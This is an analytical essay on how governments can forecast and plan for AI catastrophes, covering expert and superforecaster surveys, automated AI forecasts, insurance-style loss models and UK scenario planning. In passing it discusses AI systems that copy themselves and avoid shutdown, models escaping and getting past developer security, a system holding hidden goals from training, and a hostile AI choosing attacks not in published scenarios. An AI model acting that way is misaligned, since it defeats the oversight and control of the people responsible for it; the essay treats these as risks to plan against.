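In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, they read, argued and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

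The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change not to the debate but to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort and misunderstanding don't explain the result.

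The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would resolve by 2030 and would move people's estimates as much as possible. Suppose a sceptic thinks the risk is 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal today's estimate:

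0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

By the study's measures, this is a fairly strong crux. But even a "yes" leaves the sceptic far below 20%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration of such abilities. Worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI abilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

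The sceptics and the worried participants agreed much more about the distant future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. They still disagreed about timing, as the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

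These dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a sudden end to humanity is very unlikely. Worried participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups drew on a reasonable set of past cases, and a test result from 2030 won't settle which set is the right comparison for AI.

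The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between their estimates doesn't show how common either view is. The gap may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. Several sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

### How the definition of harm changes the estimate

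The 2022 tournament shows how much the harm threshold alone affects forecasts, because the same people estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity and the chance that it would kill everyone over the same period. The superforecasters' median was lower for the second outcome by a factor of 5.6, and the experts' median was lower by a factor of 4.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For each type of AI risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave on average a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous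 AI abilities and a 21.0% chance from AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks. With cost-effective safeguards, both figures fell to about 12%.

Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. The 2025 estimates are at least 60 times higher, but they cover a much wider range of events. The tournaments' threshold was about 800 million deaths, whereas the panel's was one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because, by some estimates, AI was already causing more damage than that each year.

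Besides the threshold, the raters also differed. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Each risk had 34 to 163 raters, who may have been especially worried about their own subject.

The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it would be wrong to calculate it by adding the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be little higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

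Asking one panel about several levels of harm would give a fairer comparison. LEAP asked about smaller harms in Wave 9, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

### Whether present methods can reach general ability

Differences in definitions and samples explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the rest to three disputes about how AI develops and spreads, including whether developers can reach AGI by improving current methods.

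Developers have made models better largely by training them with more computation and data. Each time they double the computation, the model's prediction errors fall by a roughly constant proportion, and this has held across a very wide range of sizes. People who expect this pattern to lead to AGI see no principled reason for it to stop at any particular point. They also note that the same general approach has produced systems competent in coding, mathematics and medicine, which suggests that the models are learning something general. If developers run short of human writing to train on, they can use AI to generate more data.

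Critics reply that predicting text well is different from understanding the world. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models have no internal model of how the world works and cannot plan properly. Models that do well on familiar kinds of problem can fail on unfamiliar ones. Developers may also run out of good human text for training between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether artificial data can fully replace it. The most pessimistic critics argue that present systems can't even invent the methods that would replace them, because that takes a creative leap these systems can't make.

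The pessimistic version has become hard to defend now that AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Critics can still argue that present methods should do best in mathematics, since a computer can check the answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems that require many steps and a grasp of cause and effect. Such tests are difficult to design because similar problems may have appeared in the model's training data.

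### How fast society will adopt capable AI

People who expect capable AI to spread quickly point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They argue that more capable systems will spread even faster, because an AI that can learn a job while doing it could also work out how to fit into a company. They add that firms and countries that held back would fall behind their rivals.

Those who expect slow adoption think user numbers are the wrong measure. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began using electricity, partly because owners had to reorganise production around it. AI adoption also faces obstacles that smarter models alone would not remove: regulation, liability law, hostile workers and voters, and a shortage of robots for physical work.

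The evidence so far fits both views, since economists would expect slow early gains even from a technology that later transforms the economy. People's own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to be careful with employee surveys that rely on such impressions.

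Slow adoption would give a government more time to deal with unemployment, but no extra time to deal with an escaped model.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

If AI systems do more of the work of AI research, the effect on progress depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose the next doubling of AI ability takes 12 months. Ten doublings would then take about four and a half years if each took 20% less time than the one before, and about 26 years if each took 20% more.

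Those who expect a rapid acceleration think that once AI can do most of the research, years of progress could happen in months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders noticed. Others, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, expect continuous change. They think AI that speeds up research modestly should come before AI that speeds it up dramatically, and that each stage would have visible effects and give governments some warning. Even Christiano's "slow" case is fast by normal standards. In it, the world economy doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it ever doubles in a single year.

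A more sceptical group thinks bottlenecks will outweigh the gains from automating research. Researchers may find the easiest improvements first, and extra AI researchers help less if they have to wait for chips or the results of long experiments. On this view, AI that far exceeds human ability could arrive a decade or more after AI that automates research.

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic supports the people who expect acceleration, particularly if AI caused most of it. It doesn't rule out bottlenecks, because a company could double its pace once and then stop getting faster. How long the next few doublings take would be better evidence, but companies hold most of the data.

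### Disagreement about the economic effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement is about AI's progress and how much is about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of three levels of AI ability in 2030. At the "slow" level, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. At the "rapid" level, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave the rapid level a 14% chance on average.

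Respondents also forecast economic growth, both overall and for each level of AI. The researchers then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts. These are the results for economists' forecasts of US growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
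| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that is about how AI would affect the economy. The pattern was the same for employment and inequality. These results contradict Cunningham's 2025 conclusion that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the AI.

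The 0.3% is so small partly because most economists think even rapid progress would change growth only modestly. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, that difference therefore moves their growth forecasts only about a tenth of a percentage point apart. Yet even when they all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%. The chance of rapid progress would have a much larger effect on the forecast of someone who expected it to bring growth of 19% or more.

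The sample included few people with such views, and the researchers capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts. They also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different technologies under the same label. If one person pictured AI that barely qualified as "rapid" and another pictured something far more capable, the researchers would count the resulting difference in forecasts as disagreement about economics. The written explanations suggest that this was a minor problem, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

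Growth and catastrophe are different questions, but better forecasts of AI progress may not do much to settle the disagreement about either. The sceptics and worried experts of 2023 gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, but differed more than a hundredfold on the chance that it would destroy humanity by then. When LEAP members answered Karger and colleagues' scenario question in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher chance than the original respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

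## The case for putting a probability on rare outcomes

People who want governments to use numerical forecasts accept that experts disagree widely about AI. They see the disagreement as a reason to write the probabilities down, because a government has to decide how much to spend whether or not it states a probability.

### The probability hidden in a budget

Suppose officials propose a £20 million-a-year programme to find escaped AI models and shut them down. They think an escape would do £100 billion of damage and that the programme would prevent half of it. The programme is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an escape is higher than the cost divided by the damage prevented:

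break-even probability = £20 million ÷ £50 billion = 0.04% a year

A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the programme because an escape is "too unlikely" is assuming that the chance is below 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, while one who funds it is assuming that the chance is higher.

The calculation also shows how precise the estimate has to be. If every credible forecast lies between 0.1% and 1%, the programme is worth buying at either end, so the forecasters don't need to agree. If the forecasts run from 0.01% to 0.1%, the decision depends on who is right, and it makes sense to spend more on finding out. Ministers may have other reasons for a decision, such as a legal duty, but they can weigh those more openly once the calculation is written down.

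Two officials can agree that an escape is "unlikely" without realizing that one means 10% and the other means 0.01%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy debates on such complicated subjects are much harder without a reference set of probabilities. People can start from the reference figure and explain why they are more or less worried. Mistakes are also easier to see when forecasts are written as numbers. Britain's estimate of up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease was badly wrong, and anyone can work out how wrong because officials recorded it.

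A number is also easier to revise than a word like "unlikely", because new evidence can raise or lower it by a specific amount. Suppose an official starts with a 0.1% chance of an escape, which is odds of 1 to 999. Testers then find that a new model can get past its developer's security. If the official thinks this finding is ten times as likely if an escape is coming as if one is not, the odds rise tenfold, to 10 to 999, or about 1%. A colleague can dispute the factor of ten.

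### What Panel Wave 9 asked

In LEAP's ninth round (Wave 9), from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about global catastrophes, counting only those in which the deaths occur within five years. Respondents gave one probability for a catastrophe from any source and another for one directly caused by AI.

They also gave separate forecasts for slow progress up to 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, with AI at least as good as the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe. The estimates in the last column don't depend on a particular speed of progress and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

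| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve before 2030. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to take protective measures before any event could kill a tenth of humanity.

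The panel also estimated the chance of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters put the chance that it happens by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyber attacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

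The 62% covers events as different as a train crash that kills 50 people and a $100 billion loss, which would be among the costliest disasters on record. The thresholds can be used to compare expected losses roughly. A 62% chance of 50 deaths is an expected loss of 31 deaths, while a 2% chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 16 million. Both are minimums, and the smaller event could be far worse than its threshold. Even so, a planner who prepared only for the likelier event would probably miss most of the expected harm.

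The panel's figures for catastrophes from any source can help planners divide a budget between AI and other dangers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of some global catastrophe by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. The share attributed to AI fell to roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while those who gave it a smaller share thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial on their own.

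Some of the harms, such as the spread of authoritarian government, would not show up in a death toll. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two more would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert forecast little change.

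Forecasters who give catastrophe a low probability may already be assuming that governments will act. The median expert surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If experts give catastrophe only a 2% chance partly because they expect such restrictions, a minister can't cite the 2% as a reason not to impose them.

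### What conditional forecasts offer a planner

Conditional forecasts let a planner separate the argument about how fast AI will improve from the argument about how dangerous it would be. Treating progress as either slow or rapid, with nothing in between, the overall chance of a catastrophe is:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

The economists in the 2025–26 survey gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. Combined with the panel's forecasts, that implies a 0.21% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 (0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 0.08%). Someone who raised only the chance of rapid progress, to 50%, after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic would get 0.54%. Because the calculation keeps the inputs separate, people who disagree about the result can see whether they disagree about how fast AI will progress or how dangerous it would be.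 The panel's own forecast of 0.3% corresponds to roughly a 24% chance of rapid progress, although medians from different questions need not fit together exactly.

A conditional forecast is most useful if officials can tell whether its condition has been met. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Testers can check that ability, so a government could decide in advance how to respond if a model passed. The extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, which gives officials a rough idea of how much a safeguard could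 be worth.

Researchers have also looked for ways to choose better conditions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of linked questions about AI risk, to find the early events whose outcomes would change a forecast most. A government that can monitor only a few events would want to start with those.

As in the earlier example of a licensing law, two conditional forecasts may differ for reasons other than the condition itself. In a world with rapid progress, governments may also regulate less, or countries may be racing each other. The table therefore does not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%.

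An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose strict and loose regulation are equally likely, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% under strict regulation and 5% under loose regulation. The speed of AI makes no difference to the risk. However, progress is rapid in 80% of the loosely regulated futures and in only 20% of the strictly regulated ones. The conditional forecasts are then:

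- If progress is rapid: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%
- If progress is slow: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

Rapid progress looks more than twice as dangerous, but a policy that only slowed AI down would save nobody. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its scenarios as only "partially" identifying the risk that rapid progress adds. Researchers can better estimate a policy's effect by asking forecasters about the policy directly. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that participants in the epidemic study also gave forecasts for several sets of safeguards. These forecasts are still only judgements about what a safeguard would do.

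Anyone deciding how fast AI should advance also has to consider what benefits would be lost or delayed if progress were slower. In the panel's next round, the same kinds of respondents answered questions about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they expected large gains in health and income but almost no change in life satisfaction.

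### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Surveying a panel of experts takes weeks, and the answers can soon be out of date. Wave 9 closed five months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models and updated weekly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each model runs its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four.

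On 10 September, the four models' median estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the expert panel's. For 2050, the estimates ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the median is 6%, the middle two estimates must average 6%, so the three highest were all between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

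Spread evenly over the 4.3 years to the end of 2030, a 0.47% chance is about 0.11% a year. That is roughly 110 times the 0.001% floor in the older British guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. But the floor applied to the next year alone, and the models did not spread the risk evenly. They gave only a 0.01% chance for the next twelve months, which is ten times the floor. The average yearly risk implied by their answers changes a good deal over the century:

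| Period | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to the end of 2030 | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

These rates are approximate because each comes from the difference between two medians. If they are roughly right, a government that looks only a year or two ahead would miss the much larger risk that soon follows. Measures that take five or ten years to build, such as new laws and trained staff, would be ready for the most dangerous period only if work began while the yearly rate was still tiny.

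AIRO also covers smaller harms, including epidemics, cyber incidents and cases in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. An incident can reach a threshold through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, so one death counts as $2.2 million of damage. The institute states this exchange rate openly, so critics can challenge it.

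The models also make conditional forecasts. Their median forecast for the best score on the Epoch index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a higher score, one it gave only a 25% chance of being beaten, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%. Officials could look up the real score in March 2027 and see which forecast applied.

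AIRO's main advantage over a panel is that it updates faster, but its headline number can change even when the danger has not. New models replace old ones as they move up the index, and the models' forecasts for 2050 differed by a factor of five. If a model with forecasts like GPT-6 Astra's replaced Opus 5, the median would probably rise even if nothing had happened in the world. Planners would learn more by following each model's forecasts over time, though there is a separate dispute about whether forecasts this small can be trusted at all.

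*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving similar systems legal force. A public agency or another outside body would run several forecasting models with read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's research continued as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulation before testers had found a dangerous ability in a finished model. The evidence METR gathered inside Anthropic gives some reason to think this access would improve the forecasts, but companies would have to open their most valuable secrets to an outsider.

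### Separate writers and underwriters

All these forecasts treat an AI catastrophe as a single event, without describing how it would happen. A forecaster who has thought of only three ways for AI to kill millions of people may give too low a probability because they missed a fourth. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. It proposes a procedure for identifying more possible disasters and putting a price on each one.

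One approach divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of, with the aim of moving as many as possible out of the last group before they happen. A team writes a detailed account of a single catastrophe and passes it to underwriters, the insurance specialists who estimate how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. The underwriters also keep track of real events. The organisers combine all the estimates, publish the account with the new total, and commission another account.

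The accounts are much more specific than a question on a forecasting platform. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. The account includes the time of day and the reason nobody notices. Underwriters need such details to estimate the losses, and officials can use them to find points where someone could have stopped the attack. For instance, a suspicious request to the AI system could prompt the security services to check laboratories for the necessary materials.

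The loss model comes from insurance. If N catastrophes happen in a given period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, then:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Nobody knows N or the losses in advance, so the underwriters estimate averages. For each type of catastrophe, f is how many times it happens per year on average and s is its average severity, meaning the loss each time. The expected loss for all types together is:

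expected yearly loss = f₁ × s₁ + f₂ × s₂ + f₃ × s₃ + …

Here is an example with three accounts and invented figures:

| Catastrophe | Frequency per year | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty AI system halts card payments for a week | 0.02 | £5 billion | £100 million |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off a region's electricity | 0.01 | £20 billion | £200 million |
| An AI-assisted epidemic | 0.001 | £1 trillion | £1 billion |

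The expected loss is £1.3 billion a year, but about 97 years in every 100 would pass without any of these events, and a single epidemic would cost £1 trillion. A finance ministry would therefore want to know the spread of possible losses as well as the average, and the model covers both.

An analyst who counted only past events would put the expected loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues allow that the analyst might think of some of the dangers anyway. If the chance of thinking of each one is 30%, the analyst's estimate would average £390 million a year and miss the other £910 million. On this model, the procedure helps most in its early rounds and where nobody would otherwise imagine disasters.

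The comparison assumes that the underwriters are roughly right. If the true frequency of the epidemic is a tenth of their estimate, the total falls from £1.3 billion to £400 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of an imagined catastrophe can't be checked against reality. They add a term for the underwriters' errors but assume that these errors average out to zero. If underwriters consistently guess too high or too low about AI, more rounds will not correct the error.

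The writers and the underwriters work separately so that a frightening story does not raise the probability assigned to it. People who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing may well come to think it likely. Underwriters can find an account vivid and well researched and still estimate that the event would happen once in a million years. The separation may also make it easier for writers to describe strange possibilities, because they don't have to defend a number. In Britain's risk assessment, by contrast, one department both writes the scenario and estimates its probability.

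Separating the writers of disaster scenarios from the underwriters who assess them works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues consider a "red line event", an imagined disaster whose expected loss is large enough to make a regulator delay or ban AI. If the underwriters share the writers' fears, the procedure could give an exaggerated disaster official backing. This danger is greatest in the early rounds, because one inflated estimate makes up a fifth of the average after five rounds but only a fiftieth after fifty. The procedure improves on ordinary alarm only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the claimed losses grow.

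The loss model also assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely. Real attacks tend to cluster, for example after criminals discover a new weakness in common software, and a power failure can bring down banks and transport. Carpenter and colleagues think later versions could allow for this. A harder problem is that a hostile AI system might read the published accounts and choose something that is not in them. Human attackers could also learn from the accounts, so the organisers would have to keep some secret, even though others could then neither check those accounts nor learn from them.

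### The terrorism insurance precedent

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. Each year, the Treasury publishes a hypothetical attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*.

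The 2026 scenario begins with terrorists crashing a hijacked cargo plane into a group of data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud provider with malware, and service takes up to a week to return. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and the kinds of building affected. Insurers then calculate the damage to property and businesses, the disability claims, and how much they and the government would each pay. In an earlier exercise about attacks on nuclear power plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion.

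The programme has run eleven of these exercises since 2016. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. More than 700 may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of its value comes from repetition, because insurers and officials get better at estimating losses they have never seen.

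The terrorism programme is strong evidence that insurers can estimate the cost of an imaginary disaster, but weaker evidence that they can estimate how often one will happen, because the Treasury asks mainly about losses. The 2025 proposal by Carpenter and colleagues needs both figures. For AI, the frequency is more disputed, and underwriters would have to set it low to calm exaggerated fears. A government that copied the terrorism programme directly for AI would learn how bad each disaster could be, but would need someone else, perhaps a forecasting panel, to estimate the probability.

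Insurers may also struggle with the largest losses. They know a great deal about buildings and businesses in Virginia, but an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others. The essay argues that an AI-designed epidemic or a huge cyber attack would do kinds of damage that insurers already study, whatever part AI played in causing them. It adds that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, yet terrorism insurance is now a thriving market. This is a good argument for trying the method on medium-sized disasters, such as the failure of a cloud provider. It is less convincing for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, since few insurers would survive to pay the claims and most of the loss would not be insured.

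*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, is less optimistic about relying on underwriters. It argues that they lack the data they need to set prices, namely how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and companies are adopting AI much faster than that. The paper recommends that the federal government first build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which American aviation staff report safety problems. The database would let underwriters check their estimates for the smaller accidents that may lead to a global catastrophe, though it could not show how often AI will cause the catastrophe itself.

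## The case for planning with scenarios that carry no probabilities

Insurers need a rough estimate of how often a disaster will happen, and for AI nobody has one that most experts accept. Supporters of scenario planning think governments can prepare without one. Officials write several detailed accounts of the future, give none of them a probability, and check how a policy would work in each.

Defence ministries already do something similar. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners argue about how likely a particular war is, but don't wait to agree before working out a response. A scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to cope with unprepared. On this view, a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 needs a full plan even if officials think it unlikely, and so does the early arrival of AGI. The escaped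 model would also qualify, because it could do great harm and a government with no legal power over the cloud provider could hardly pass a law in the few days it had to act.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces the approach to RAND after the Second World War, when researchers there tried to calculate the best strategy for a nuclear war. Their first model left out so many important factors that its best strategy was to send a fleet of ageing bombers, carrying no bombs, to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned to writing imaginary case histories instead. No one had lived through a war between two nuclear powers, so he wanted to give planners "ersatz experience" of one.

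Leaving out probabilities can also stop officials from ignoring small ones. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) argue in *The Rise of the Futurists* that people tend to round very small probabilities down to zero. Before September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they did not act because they thought the plot very unlikely. In an exercise, everyone has to assume that the event is happening. During Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, participants found that hospitals had no capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities clashed over policy. These findings are useful whether the yearly chance of such an attack is 1% or 0.01%.

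The comparison with defence also suggests that this kind of planning can be expensive. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, yet COVID-19 caught it unprepared. They argue that a country preparing for every imaginable threat could do little else. Defence planners also know roughly who might attack and with what weapons, while AI planners have to guess at the technology as well.

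### How the UK government built its AI scenarios

British officials have written two sets of AI scenarios. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), analysts consulted more than 70 experts and worked fast to finish in time to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They chose five uncertainties that were both important and hard to predict: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. They described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

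The analysts then compared every extreme with every other and discarded combinations that did not fit together. Deciding that very unsafe AI and very wide use can't coexist, for example, would remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still vary in 2³ = 8 ways. These checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

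Although the experts did not have to say which futures were most likely, the analysts had already used a rough idea of likelihood to cut the 32 combinations to 13. They called a combination "implausible" if they thought it very unlikely, but did not state a cut-off. Plausibility is also a risky test for a technology that changes this fast. Montgomery and Nelson advise planners to avoid scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. A planner who followed that advice strictly in 2020 might have rejected a scenario containing the AI systems of 2026.

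### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026. The scenarios cover six uncertainties, because analysts now treat job losses separately from how widely people use AI. They score each uncertainty from 1 to 5, and both ends of the scale are plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
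|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and companies give AI systems little freedom to act. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but anyone can download models that nearly match the best private ones, and criminals widely use these downloadable models. AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Most people keep their jobs in Augmented Growth, while unemployment reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system has goals, acquired in training, that its operators don't know about.

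The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work, in line with its view of deep uncertainty. The scenarios' design would also make probabilities awkward to assign. The five futures overlap, and the real one could mix several of them or move from one to another, so they are not separate outcomes whose chances could add up to 100%. The analysts also left out anything the UK government might do, so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. In the earlier set, the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it did not expect any of those futures to happen exactly as written.

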